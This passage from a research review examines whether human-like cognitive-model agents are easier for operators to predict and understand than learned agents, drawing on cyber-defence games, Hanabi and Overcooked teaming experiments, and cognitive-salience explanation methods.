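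Exaggerating a motion to make it more legible also helps only up to a point. In a further experiment, 297 people watched a dot take paths that departed from the expected one by different amounts. Moderate exaggeration helped, but further exaggeration brought no clear benefit. When 90 other people saw only the first half of the motion, those who watched the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who watched a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

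An operator with several drones often won't know where each is going, so legible motion, which makes a drone's destination clear early, could be more useful to her than motion that looks natural. A drone guided by a cognitive model might choose the same roof as a person would but fly there along a path that makes its choice hard to guess. A designer can make the path legible under any policy, provided the drone chooses its destination before it sets off.

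### Attackers that learn from experience

Research on cyber defence may bear less directly on whether people can foresee an IBL agent than it first seems. *A Cyber-War Between Bots* (Du, Prebot and colleagues, 2023) compared an IBL attacker with an efficient attacker that followed a fixed, deterministic strategy. Both tried to reach an important server in a simulated network. The results suggested that the IBL attacker could be harder to defend against.

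The experiment was a simulation in which programs played both sides, as the paper's title indicates. It shows that an attacker that learns can be harder for an automated defender to handle than a fixed one, perhaps because it changes its approach after a failure. It does not show what a person would have expected either attacker to do. If the defenders had been people, the result might suggest that human-like agents are harder to foresee.

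Moisan and Gonzalez (2017), in *Security under Uncertainty*, did use human defenders, 927 of them, though their adaptive attacker was not an IBL model. In each of 100 rounds, the attacker either hacked or did nothing, and the defender either watched the network or did nothing. Watching during a hack gained 3 points on average, and watching for no reason cost 2. An unwatched hack cost 10 points. Defenders started with 200 points and faced one of three attackers:

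- The random attacker hacked half the time.
- The minimax attacker hacked at random in 2 rounds out of 15 on average, a rate that gives the defender the same expected result whatever she does.
- The adaptive attacker chose its best reply to how often the defender had watched so far. With these payoffs, it hacked if she had watched less than two thirds of the time and otherwise did nothing.

The table adds the highest forecasting accuracy that each attacker's rule allows to the scores that Moisan and Gonzalez report:

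| Attacker | Highest possible forecasting accuracy | Final points with best play | Defenders' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 250 | 156 |
| Adaptive | Nearly 100% | 395.5 | 132 |
| Minimax | 87% | 66.7 | 67 |

A defender's score is a poor measure of how well she can predict an attacker. People scored best against the attacker that nobody could forecast, but they didn't need to forecast it because watching every round was the best reply. They scored worst against the minimax attacker, even though always guessing "no hack" would have been right 87 percent of the time.

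Someone who knew the adaptive attacker's rule and kept count could have predicted it almost perfectly and nearly doubled her points, but the average defender lost points. People watched in 67 percent of rounds, which was about the right number, but they often chose the wrong rounds. When they knew the exact payoffs, they did as well against this attacker as against the random one (163 and 159 points). When they didn't know how likely a watched hack was to succeed, their average against the adaptive attacker fell to 107. So even a simple rule can be hard to use if it depends on a running history, as an IBL agent's choices do.

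There is some evidence that people can learn to anticipate a fixed attacker. In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) studied how 120 people changed their tactics against the direct attacker Beeline and the stealthier Meander. As people learned to lose less to Beeline, they took more actions before an attack and fewer in response to one. Those who faced Meander improved little.

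This fits the view that people learn simple, direct behaviour most easily, but defenders facing Beeline had more room to improve than those facing Meander. A passive defender would lose 160 points per episode to Beeline and 100 to Meander. Actual defenders lost averages of 56 and 35, about 35 percent of the passive defender's loss in each case. Prebot and colleagues inferred anticipation from people's actions rather than asking them where the attacker would go next.

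A newer game, from *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), comes closer to measuring forecasts. People defend a six-node network against a live attacker trained by deep Q-learning (Q-learning with a neural network). At each step, both sides pick a node, and the attack fails only if they pick the same one. A defender usually has to foresee an attack to block it, although she might sensibly guard a valuable node even if she thinks another is a more likely target. The attacker is a learned agent, so the study can't show whether a cognitive one would be easier to anticipate. Researchers could test this by adding an IBL attacker to the game and asking defenders for a forecast before each move.

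### The missing comparison

None of these experiments asked people to predict the actions of both a cognitive-model agent and a learned agent that performed equally well, so there is no direct evidence here that people predict IBL or RPD agents better than learned ones. Experiments with human-agent teams have mostly collected ratings of how predictable a teammate seemed. Research on language models has examined how people generalise from a model's answers, which is a different kind of prediction.

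The indirect evidence gives more support to the rival view. People learned where Marvin failed when its mistakes were simple and consistent, and they seem to have learned to anticipate Beeline's direct attacks. Human-like agents might still have an advantage in unfamiliar situations, before people have had time to learn an agent's habits. Anderson and colleagues' war game could test this by giving a cognitive agent the same 14 decisions as the learned one. If being human-like helps, people should predict the cognitive agent better during the first few decisions, and the difference should be largest where the learned agent's choices went against their intuitions.

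## Experiments that pair people with cognitive, rule-based and learned teammates

The experiments that come closest to comparing human-like and learned agents had people work with different kinds of agent and then rate them as teammates. They did not ask people to predict what the agents would do.

Much of this work uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand except their own. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards, and the pair shares eight hint tokens and gets one back for each discard. A player who misunderstands a hint may play a card that doesn't fit, which wastes the card, and the third such mistake ends the game. People and agents communicate only through their moves, so no partner looks or sounds more human than another.

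### A rule-based and a learned partner with similar scores

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) paired 29 people with two agents. SmartBot follows hand-written rules and uses conventions common among human players. It tracks what each player knows and, as Bard and colleagues explain, assumes its partner follows the same rules. The other agent learned through other-play, a training method that shuffles interchangeable labels to prevent arbitrary codes.

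The comparison varied how closely the agents behaved like people, because SmartBot's hints mean roughly what a human player's would. But SmartBot's rules don't come from a theory of how people think, so the comparison didn't vary how closely the agents' decision processes resembled people's in the way Cognitive AI requires.

Siu and colleagues expected the learned agent to do better. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, it had averaged 15.8 points with people, compared with 9.2 for a self-play agent, although each person played only one game with each. Pairs of people average 17 points on the website Hanab.live, according to Kantack. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is impossible, so this average is only a rough guide to how well people play.

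After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71). But in a final comparison, people favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted, understood and found reliable. Answers to the eighth question, about mental workload, did not clearly favour either agent. Some people found that playing with the learned agent took little mental effort because they had given up cooperating with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

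Some people preferred SmartBot even though they scored much higher with the learned agent. Three people scored 24 out of 25 in a game with the learned agent, and all three chose the strongest available preference for SmartBot. One of them earned 70 points over three games with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot.

People's ratings after each game were less one-sided. The 19 self-described experienced players rated the learned agent much lower than the ten novices did, for example on teamwork, comfort and how well they understood its intentions. The novices rated the two agents about the same. Ratings of trust and reliability did not differ significantly between the agents at this stage. The difference in trust appeared only in the final comparison, where a general liking for one partner could easily have influenced every answer.

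Siu and colleagues used the same questions to measure reliability and predictability, although the two are different. A partner who always discards the card you have just pointed out is unreliable but easy to predict. The experiment therefore found that people preferred SmartBot, but did not establish that they could predict it better.

Siu and colleagues suggest that the experts' dislike fits Klein's theory of recognition-primed decisions, because experts can make less use of their knowledge of familiar positions when a partner plays unlike anyone they have met. This is plausible, and it would mean that human-like behaviour matters most to experienced operators, but the supporting evidence is weak. Siu and colleagues note that people's experience correlated significantly with their scores when they played with SmartBot but not with the learned agent. However, the two correlations were similar,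 at 0.25 and 0.19.

An agent that resembles a person doesn't necessarily get better ratings. Siu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Claire Liang and co-workers tested a rule-based agent that applied principles of human conversation to its hints. People were more likely to mistake this agent for a person, but that was the only significant survey result.

### Eight partners and 241 people

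The preference for SmartBot might reflect a general weakness of learned agents or a weakness of that particular one. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested a wider range of partners. Each of 241 people played four games with each of two agents, and the researchers left the first game with each agent out of the analysis. They drew the agents at random from a pool of eight:

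- RandomBot, which makes any legal move
- SmartBot and HolmesBot, which follow written rules
- the learned agent from the 2021 experiment's other-play method
- Any-Play, a learned agent that trained with deliberately varied partners
- three off-belief agents, at levels 1, 2 and 4

Off-belief agents were among the best rated, so people can prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one. None of these agents had learned from human games. Their success is hard to attribute to human-like behaviour, because level 1 uses hints much less like a person than the higher levels do. Clearly better ratings for level 4 than for level 1 would support the idea that people prefer agents that behave more like humans, but Siu and colleagues discuss the three off-belief agents as a group. They also had to leave out agents that imitate human players, the learned agents that most resemble people, because the developers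 had not released them.

In the 2021 experiment, SmartBot and the other-play agent achieved comparable scores, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. The 2025 paper describes the two agents' ratings as comparable and incorrectly adds that the 2021 experiment found the same, though elsewhere it cites that experiment as evidence that people rated the other-play agent poorly.

The 2025 ratings could still be right. In 2021, only the experienced players rated the learned agent lower, and they made up two thirds of the group. Most of the 241 participants in 2025 came from a general pool of research volunteers, which probably included more novices. The overall ratings may therefore differ because the two experiments had different proportions of novices and experts, even if each group's preferences were the same. Relatively few people in 2025 would have played with both agents, so most could not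 compare them directly.

#### What the ratings followed

Siu and colleagues also asked which properties of an agent predict its ratings. They added up people's answers on teamwork, understanding, trust, predictability and expected future performance to get a teamwork rating of up to 35 points. They then correlated it with the score that people achieved with the agent and with measurements from games between agents:

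| Property | Correlation with rating, all eight agents | Correlation without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with its own copy | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Link between one player's move and the next player's | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
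| Plays a card it knows is playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.20 means the score accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in ratings, so people judged their partners largely on something other than points. This agrees with the 2021 result.

The basis for people's ratings of the agents is much harder to identify. Most of these properties have one value per agent, so without RandomBot each correlation rests on only seven agents, however many people rated them. The three off-belief agents had a greater variety of actions than the other four, so variety would correlate with ratings if people preferred those three for any reason. The correlation therefore doesn't show that operators want a search drone to vary its actions more.

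The evidence about obviously bad moves is stronger. For example, if the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and hints have told an agent that it holds the red 3, discarding that card looks like an obvious mistake. Siu and colleagues estimate that an agent's rating falls by 9 points for each percentage-point increase in such discards. But these discards made up at most 0.5 percent of any agent's moves, except RandomBot's, so the largest difference between the other agents corresponds to about 4.5 points. Including RandomBot lowers the estimate from 9 points to 2.5.

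People's reactions during the games support the same idea without relying on so few agents. Players could press a button to mark a partner's last move as questionable. Of the presses after an agent played a card, 43 percent concerned a card that was certain to be unplayable given the agent's information, and of those after an agent discarded, 13 percent concerned a card that was certain to be playable. When agents played each other, each kind of move made up about 1 percent of moves or less, again leaving out RandomBot.

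A few such moves can therefore lose an agent much of people's goodwill. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that look bad, or explaining the moves to people beforehand. This training could improve ratings but worsen performance, because some good moves look bad at first. They give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose "Move 37" against Lee Sedol first seemed to be an error and later proved decisive.

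### Adding a human partner

Neither of the experiments above included human teammates, so they can't show how people would rate a person who played the same game. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The rule-based agent, Piers, follows strategies that its developers derived from human play. The learned agent, Rainbow, learned by playing with Piers.

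The students rated each partner from 1 to 6 on two new questionnaires. One covers how cooperative a partner seems, including an item on predictability, and the other covers the sense of being a team. These are the average ratings:

| Rating | Person | Piers (rule-based) | Rainbow (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Predictability (one item) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
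| Sense of being a team, overall | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Partner's contribution to the team | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution to the team | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Piers was rated close to the human partner, with a small difference in cooperativity and no significant difference in the overall sense of being a team. Both were rated far above Rainbow. At first sight, this is good evidence that behavioural resemblance matters, because ratings rose with how human-like the partner's play was.

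But the experiment put the learned agent at a disadvantage. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) found that most Rainbow agents trained with rule-based partners played well only with the partners they had trained with. The Rainbow agent in this experiment had trained only with Piers. Attig and colleagues therefore expected it to do worse, and chose it partly to check that their questionnaires could distinguish good partners from bad ones. The questionnaires did so, but a capable learned agent might have received much better ratings.

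Other results also suggest that skill mattered. The students' ratings of a partner's cooperativity correlated strongly with how competent they thought the partner was, at 0.84 for the person, 0.76 for Piers and 0.67 for Rainbow. Attig and colleagues leave the link between their scales and objective measures such as game scores for later research, so it is unclear how much of Rainbow's low rating came from poor play. The students rated themselves about the same whichever partner they had, which suggests that they blamed the partner for bad games.

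The predictability ratings are the most relevant to operators. The person and Piers both averaged 3.7, barely above the middle of the scale. If only human-like behaviour mattered, the person should have scored higher. Perhaps Piers made up for being less human by following fixed rules, or perhaps two games with a stranger are too few for anyone to seem predictable. Just before filling in the questionnaires, the students learned whether each partner had been a person or an agent. That could have affected the human partner's ratings, but it can't explain the gap between Piers and Rainbow, since students knew that both were artificial.

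### Cognitive models as teammates

The rule-based agents in these games resemble people at most in behaviour. Testing the effect of a human-like decision process requires having people work with an agent built on a theory of how people decide. Gonzalez's laboratory has done this more than once. DDMLab (2025), the laboratory's annual review, lists an experiment in which Yinuo Du and colleagues evaluated cognitive agents as members of cyber-defence teams. In the burning-building experiment, Seow and colleagues put IBL agents in teams with people who played either a medic or a firefighter.

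In each of 90 rounds, the person and the agent each chose one of two rooms without communicating. A firefighter could rescue $40 - f - 0.05d$ people from a room, where $f$ is the fire's intensity and $d$ is the room's distance from the entrance. A medic could rescue $70 - 5f - 0.1d$. If both chose the same room, the firefighter held back the fire and the medic could rescue $70 - f - 0.1d$, but the pair couldn't rescue more people than the room contained.

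Suppose both rooms have a fire of 8 and are 100 units from the entrance. If the firefighter and medic go to different rooms, the firefighter rescues 27 people and the medic 20, for a total of 47. If they go to the same room, they can rescue 79, provided it holds that many people. But if each room holds only 30, they can rescue only 30 together, so splitting up is better. A good partner therefore has to anticipate where the other will go.

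Seow and colleagues built two instance-based learning (IBL) partners. The level 1 agent learned which rooms gave rewards and ignored its partner. The level 2 agent used a copy of the level 1 model to predict its partner's choice, then picked the best room given that prediction. In simulations, pairs with one agent of each level did better than pairs of the same level, mainly when the partners needed to split up.

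The researchers then recruited 240 people, of whom 194 remained after attention checks and other exclusions. They scaled the team's payoff in each round from 0 for the worst available result to 1 for the best:

| Partner | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.86 |
| IBL, level 1 | 0.65 |
| IBL, level 2 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.54 |

The IBL partners closed only about a third of the gap between a random partner and an optimal one. Predicting the person's choice brought no benefit, probably because the level 2 agent's predictions were often wrong. Its model of the person used default settings and matched at most 65 percent of people's choices. A further simulation with settings fitted to each person recovered some of the level 2 agent's advantage, but no people took part in it.

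DDMLab summarises this work as showing, in both simulations and experiments, that a partner coordinates well only if it can accurately predict the person. The simulations support this directly, but the experiment with people supports it only indirectly, by showing that an agent gained nothing from a poor prediction.

The experiment tested whether the agent could predict people and did not test whether people could predict the agent. Seow and colleagues hid the partner's choices so that people would treat the task as if they were alone, which suited the level 1 model. People therefore couldn't learn how the partner tended to choose, however humanlike its memory was. They also had little reason to predict the partner, because their bonuses depended only on rounds in which the same room was best whatever the partner did.

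Even the payoffs can't show whether a human-like process helped, because the experiment compared the IBL agents only with a random partner and an optimal one. It included no learned or rule-based partner of similar ability, and almost any agent that learned something about the rooms would have beaten the random partner.

### Partners that people can set

Gonzalez has also tested a very different way to make a partner predictable. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) used a learned agent with adjustable settings in the simplified *Overcooked* kitchens. Each setting encouraged or discouraged a particular job. The agent was trained on many combinations of settings, so it could change its behaviour without retraining.

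The researchers first checked that the adjustable agent was a good partner. Fifty-nine people played 45-second rounds with this agent, whose settings were hidden and neutral, and with an ordinary self-play agent. In four of the five kitchens, teams with the adjustable agent delivered significantly more soup, and most people preferred it. In the fifth, it had no advantage in either respect. Preferences followed performance here, unlike in the 2021 Hanabi experiment. Perhaps people go by results when one partner is clearly more useful, and pay more attention to other qualities when the results are close.

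A second experiment, with 116 people, compared three versions of the adjustable agent. People could choose its settings in one version. In another, they could see the settings but not change them, and in the last the settings were hidden. The same network controlled all three, so none of them was more human-like in its decision process than the others. After each round, people rated the partner on a scale with 21 steps. The table shows how much each factor added to the ratings once McDonald and Gonzalez had allowed for the others:

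| Factor | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed, compared with hidden | 1.76 | 0.39 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings under the person's control, compared with hidden | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| One more dish delivered | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

Seeing the partner's settings made it seem more predictable, but being able to choose them added almost nothing. Between the two versions with visible settings, and after adjusting for how well the partner seemed to follow its settings, control added 0.01 to rated predictability, 0.94 to effectiveness and 0.83 to enjoyment. When people could pick a partner for a final round, they mostly chose the controllable one.

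A few words on the screen led people to rate a learned policy as more predictable, without making the policy more human-like. This is fairly strong support for the rival view that people can predict machines whose workings they can see. An operator might also find a drone more predictable if its display showed that it was currently prioritising schools over houses.

McDonald and Gonzalez also looked for signs that people want predictable partners. In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings would have delivered at least as much soup. The researchers interpret this as a preference for predictability, but it could equally be a preference for dividing the work, since a partner who only fills pots leaves the person with a clear job.

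### What else differed between the partners

Even where people clearly preferred the more human-like partner, the partners differed in other ways that could explain the preference, such as how familiar their conventions were. SmartBot used conventions that experienced players already knew. Some other-play agents used a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card", which a newcomer would be unlikely to guess. Human players often agree on conventions before a game, but people in the 2021 experiment had no chance to do this with either agent. If the researchers had taught them the learned agent's conventions first, the experts' objections might have disappeared. That would show that the experts needed a partner whose conventions they knew, even if those conventions weren't human ones.

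It is also difficult to separate an agent's skill from its resemblance to people. The 2021 experiment came closest to doing so, but a non-significant difference among 29 people doesn't prove that the agents were equally good. A team's score also depends on the person's efforts, so two agents can earn the same score even if one makes the person work much harder. Researchers could sensibly start by matching agents on the score they reach with people, but they would also need to check how much people changed their play to reach it.

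Consistency is another possible explanation, but these experiments did not measure it directly. The variety of actions in the 2025 experiment is not a measure of inconsistency, because an agent can use every action in the game and still do the same thing whenever a given position comes up, while an agent that uses only two actions may choose between them at random. To measure consistency, researchers would have to put an agent in the same position several times and record how often it made the same move, which they could do without human participants.

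The last problem is that researchers didn't ask people to forecast their teammates' actions, only to rate how predictable the teammates were. In the *Overcooked* experiment, delivering two more dishes was associated with about the same increase in rated predictability as making the settings visible. These ratings can't show whether predictable partners help people deliver more soup or people call a partner predictable because the round went well.

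Hanabi would be a good game for testing how well people predict a teammate's moves. A player with five cards has at most 20 possible moves: playing or discarding any card, or giving a hint about one of up to five colours or five ranks. Researchers could pause the game before the partner's turn, ask the person to predict the next move, and compare their accuracy with that of always guessing the most common move. The experts who disliked the learned agent might predict it badly, as Siu and colleagues' explanation implies, or they might predict its mistakes quite well and dislike it for making them.

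## Explanations taken from a cognitive model

In the *Overcooked* experiment, people rated a learned partner as more predictable when they could see its settings. A cognitive model can give an operator more specific information, because the quantities behind each decision refer to things she can recognise, such as a past search or a failed expectation. Displaying these quantities gives a faithful explanation, meaning one that names the factors that produced the decision. Researchers have also fitted cognitive models to learned agents to explain them from outside, which is riskier because the model may not describe the agent accurately.

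### Reading one IBL decision

Suppose the IBL drone has to choose between searching a school and a block of flats. The water is 2 metres deep, the wind is 20 km/h, and the drone has searched three schools before. Its designer made similarity fall linearly over a range of 4 metres for depth and 40 km/h for wind. The designer also set the weights and the mismatch penalty to 1, switched off the noise, and left the decay and temperature at their default values.

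| Past search | Steps ago | Depth | Wind | People found | Retrieval probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.5 m | 10 km/h | 10 | 62% |
| B | 6 | 1 m | 10 km/h | 2 | 24% |
| C | 9 | 1 m | 30 km/h | 4 | 14% |

The school's blended value is 7.2, so the drone goes there if the flats have a value of 6.5. Search A counted most because it was the most recent and the closest in depth. Wind did not affect the relative weights of the three searches, since the wind speed in each differed from the present speed by 10 km/h.

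An engineer can check this explanation by deleting search A and running the decision again. The school's value falls to 2.7 and the drone goes to the flats, so search A did determine the choice. If the operator knows something about that search that isn't in the drone's data, for example that the town had turned the school into a shelter, she has a good reason to override the drone. With the noise switched on, a complete record would also have to include the random draws.

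### Reading one recognition-primed decision

An R-CAST agent's record consists of matched cues and failed expectancies. In one of Fan and colleagues' simulated battles, an agent commanded a tank that protected an airport and a supply route. One of the agent's stored experiences has three cues: the approaching unit is an enemy, it is moving in parallel with another unit, and it is heading for the airport. The goals are to protect the airport and speed up supplies. If the units disappear or change their pattern of movement, the agent has to decide again.

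Fan and colleagues describe a run in which two units headed for the airport. The agent's human partner reported the pattern, a teammate identified one unit as an enemy, and the agent sent a tank to an attack point. When the enemy turned away, the partner reported the new pattern and the agent called off the attack. An operator who read this record would know why the tank set out and why it stopped. The agent's knowledge base also keeps the facts that support each conclusion, so the operator could trace a wrong decision back to a wrong report.

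### What a policy network exposes

An engineer can record every number in a policy network too, but few would mean anything to the operator. Researchers often summarise them with a saliency map. One method calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's output, and another alters part of the image and compares the outputs.

Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2019) argue in *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that such maps don't explain an agent's behaviour consistently and are often hard for people to interpret. For instance, a map might highlight the area around the school without showing whether the network responded to the roof, the water or a shadow.

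### Cognitive salience

Somers and colleagues propose measuring the influence of features that people have names for. Their measure, cognitive salience, is the rate at which an option's blended value changes as one feature of the current situation changes.

Suppose the water rises slightly. Each stored case becomes a little more or less similar to the present, which changes its activation. The retrieval probabilities must still add up to 1, so a case gains probability only if its similarity rises more than the average. The blended value then moves towards the outcomes of the cases that gained. If $g_{ij}$ is the rate at which the similarity of case $i$ rises with feature $f_j$, the salience of that feature is

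$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial f_j} = \frac{\mu\,\omega_j}{\tau}\sum_i P_i\,u_i\,(g_{ij}-\bar g_j), \qquad \bar g_j = \sum_i P_i\,g_{ij}$$

As in the IBL equations, $P_i$ is a case's retrieval probability, $u_i$ is its outcome, $\mu$ is the mismatch penalty, $\omega_j$ is the feature's weight and $\tau$ is the temperature. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the outcomes, presumably by mistake, since the sum would then always be zero.

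For the school, salience is about 2.4 points per metre of depth and about −0.06 points per km/h of wind. These units aren't comparable, so a display might show the effect of moving each feature by a tenth of its range, which is +0.97 for depth and −0.25 for wind. Deeper water makes the situation more like the successful search A, and stronger wind makes it more like the poorer search C. The operator could therefore expect the drone to favour the school more if the water kept rising.

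The effect stops above 2.5 metres, where the water is deeper than in any of the drone's memories. All three cases then lose similarity at the same rate, so the salience of depth drops to zero and the value stays at 8.3. An operator who saw a bar at zero might conclude that depth was harmless, when the drone had no experience of water that deep.

Salience can reveal a fault that a correct prediction would not. Somers and colleagues give the example of a module that loads a drone with supplies for a lost hiker but has a fault that stops it from ever loading water. In the case they examine, the hiker doesn't need water, and the model correctly predicts that the module won't load any, so nothing looks wrong. But the salience of every feature for water is zero, including whether the hiker needs it, which suggests that nothing would make the module load water. The example is artificial, with only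 16 combinations of needs, so someone could have found the fault by reading the list. The method would be more useful where the list is too long to read.

Both cognitive salience and the first kind of saliency map measure how an output responds to a small change in an input. If a network took depth and wind as inputs, an engineer could calculate the same kind of bars for it. The bars are readable mainly because their labels are, which doesn't require the agent to have a human-like memory. An IBL agent adds the list of past cases used to calculate the bars.

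### Fitting a cognitive model to a learned agent

In *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture*, Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2021) argue that cognitive models can provide common ground between people and learned agents. Researchers can represent both the person and the agent as cognitive models, then look for where the two models diverge.

Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, demonstrate the method in a small pursuit game. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid has to reach a goal guarded by a predator. The predator gives chase when the agent comes within two steps, so a good strategy is to pause at that distance, draw it out and slip past. The researchers proceeded as follows:

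1. They trained a network to play the game by reinforcement learning and recorded 500 games. They also recorded 500 games by an expert human player, who was one of the paper's authors.
2. They described each situation by the angle and distance to the goal, the angle and distance to the predator, and the distances to the four walls.
3. They stored each description in a cognitive model's memory, together with the move that the player made.
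4. For each new situation, the model weighted the stored moves by the similarity of their situations and chose the move with the most weight.
5. They tuned the model's settings on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest.
6. They calculated the salience of each feature.

The model of the network predicted about 85 percent of the network's moves, and the model of the human player predicted about 75 percent of that player's moves. When the models played on their own, each reached the goal in 94 percent of games, compared with 100 percent for the network and 98 percent for the human player.

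The salience values made sense. Just before the pause, the angle to the goal influenced the move most, but at the pause, the distance to the predator mattered far more. The recorded paths differed slightly. The person tended to walk straight towards the predator before pausing, while the network approached it diagonally.

These stand-ins copy past moves without taking rewards into account, so they don't show that the network reasons like a person. XAITK's *Cognitive Models for Common Ground Modeling*, a page about a software tool for this method, classifies the model as k-nearest-neighbour with extra terms for cognitive effects. K-nearest-neighbour is a standard statistical technique that predicts from the most similar past examples. An explanation from a stand-in gives the factors that influenced the stand-in, which may not be the ones that influenced the network.

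### Why 90 percent agreement may not be enough

Suppose a stand-in agrees with a learned drone on 90 percent of its turns. Most turns are routine, and a few are critical, such as those near power lines. If $a$ is the overall agreement and $q$ is the share of turns that are critical, the agreement on critical turns could be as low as

$$1-\frac{1-a}{q}$$

or zero if that number is negative. With 90 percent agreement overall, a stand-in might be right on only half the critical turns if they make up a fifth of the total, and on none of them if they make up a tenth.

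This is the worst case, but there are reasons to expect disagreements to cluster on critical turns. These turns are often rare, so the stand-in has few similar cases to learn from, and tuning it for average accuracy gives them little weight. Operators also tend to ask for an explanation when an agent surprises them, which is when the stand-in is most likely to be wrong if it has learned the agent's usual habits.

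An earlier experiment shows how uneven agreement can be. In *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues studied a network that moved a soldier in the video game StarCraft II to a green beacon or a more valuable orange one. The network always clicked on the most valuable beacon present. This worked unless the green beacon lay directly in the way, because the soldier then touched it first and earned the smaller reward.

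| Situation | Share of the network's actions that the stand-in predicted |
|---|---|
| Green beacon only | 99.95% |
| Orange beacon only | 89% |
| Both beacons, path clear | 49% |
| Both beacons, green in the way | 36% |
| All situations | 70% |

The stand-in did worst in the situation where the network failed, which is also where an operator would most want an explanation. Somers and colleagues caused part of this deliberately by starting the stand-in with an expert's choices, which included going around the green beacon. They wanted to find out whether the network distinguished a blocked path from a clear one, not to get a close match.

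A stand-in may choose the same action as the agent for a different reason. It might choose the school because the water there is deep, while the drone chooses it because the roof is large. Researchers could test this in a simulator by changing only the water depth and checking whether the drone's choices change as the salience values imply. High agreement on recorded moves isn't a substitute for this test, because large roofs and deep water may usually occur together in the recordings.

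### Whether people can use the record

A faithful record can still be too long to use. The school example had three memories and two features, but after a season of flights a drone might have hundreds of relevant cases. If 300 of them carried equal weight, the top three would account for only 1 percent of the decision. Salience shortens the record to one number per feature, but it omits the individual cases.

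Another way to shorten an explanation is to answer a narrower question. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for agents built in the belief-desire-intention framework, which Norling also used. In one example, an agent fetches coffee from a kitchen that requires a staff card. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that Ann was not in her office, where there was better coffee. The answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two parts, that the agent's own card was available and that the agent preferred it. In 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length as the full answer grew beyond ten parts.

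The same idea would suit an IBL drone. Somers and colleagues calculate salience separately for each option, but an operator who asks "Why the school and not the flats?" needs to know what affects the difference between the two options' values. If deeper water raised both values equally, depth would have a large bar for each option but wouldn't explain the choice.

Winikoff also tested the explanations on 104 participants, after exclusions, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three situations each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive explanations, and a third none. Trust was about half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that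 the system had acted correctly than people who received no explanation.

Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put people off. The study measured trust, self-rated understanding and confidence, but not whether people could predict what the system would do. It also describes the systems as trustworthy, so it can't show whether the explanations would help people notice a bad decision.

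A contrastive answer can omit the reason a person wants. In one situation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive answer explained why it hadn't tossed the pancake but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation here, perhaps because they had never considered tossing. Letting the operator name the alternative she has in mind would avoid this problem.

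*Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) reports a study that came closer to measuring prediction. It was part of COGLE, a project on explaining drones that deliver supplies in the mountains. People judged which of two AI-controlled drones was better for a mission. After each decision, they saw an explanation that compared the drones' actions and competencies in words and marked risks on a map. The explanations had only a small effect on how well people learned to pick the better drone on their own. Stefik and colleagues suggest that explanations would help more if people saw them before deciding.

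The 2019 and 2020 papers on cognitive salience present prototype displays without testing them on users, and the explanations discussed here weren't displays of that kind. Such displays could also be tiring to use. In the war-game study, Anderson and colleagues found that combining saliency maps with reward bars sometimes made people's forecasts worse and placed a disproportionately high mental load on them.

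### Who chose the features

Another objection is that readable features can hide the hardest part of a decision. The R-CAST agent's record shows that it recognised an attack on the airport, but its human partner supplied the pattern of movement. In the pursuit game, the researchers chose angles and distances as the relevant features. If the network responded to something else, such as a particular arrangement of squares, no salience bar could show it, because the stand-in had no such feature.

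The StarCraft experiment partly addresses this, because it tested whether the network represented a human concept. For each stored situation, Somers and colleagues gave the stand-in 256 numbers from one layer of the network. In a new situation, the stand-in found the stored case with the most similar numbers and copied the action taken there. If the network had represented blocked and clear paths differently, the stand-in should have told them apart. Instead, it confused them in both directions. When a beacon wasn't in the way, the stand-in still went around it about half the time. In a separate analysis of the same numbers, the two situations overlapped completely.

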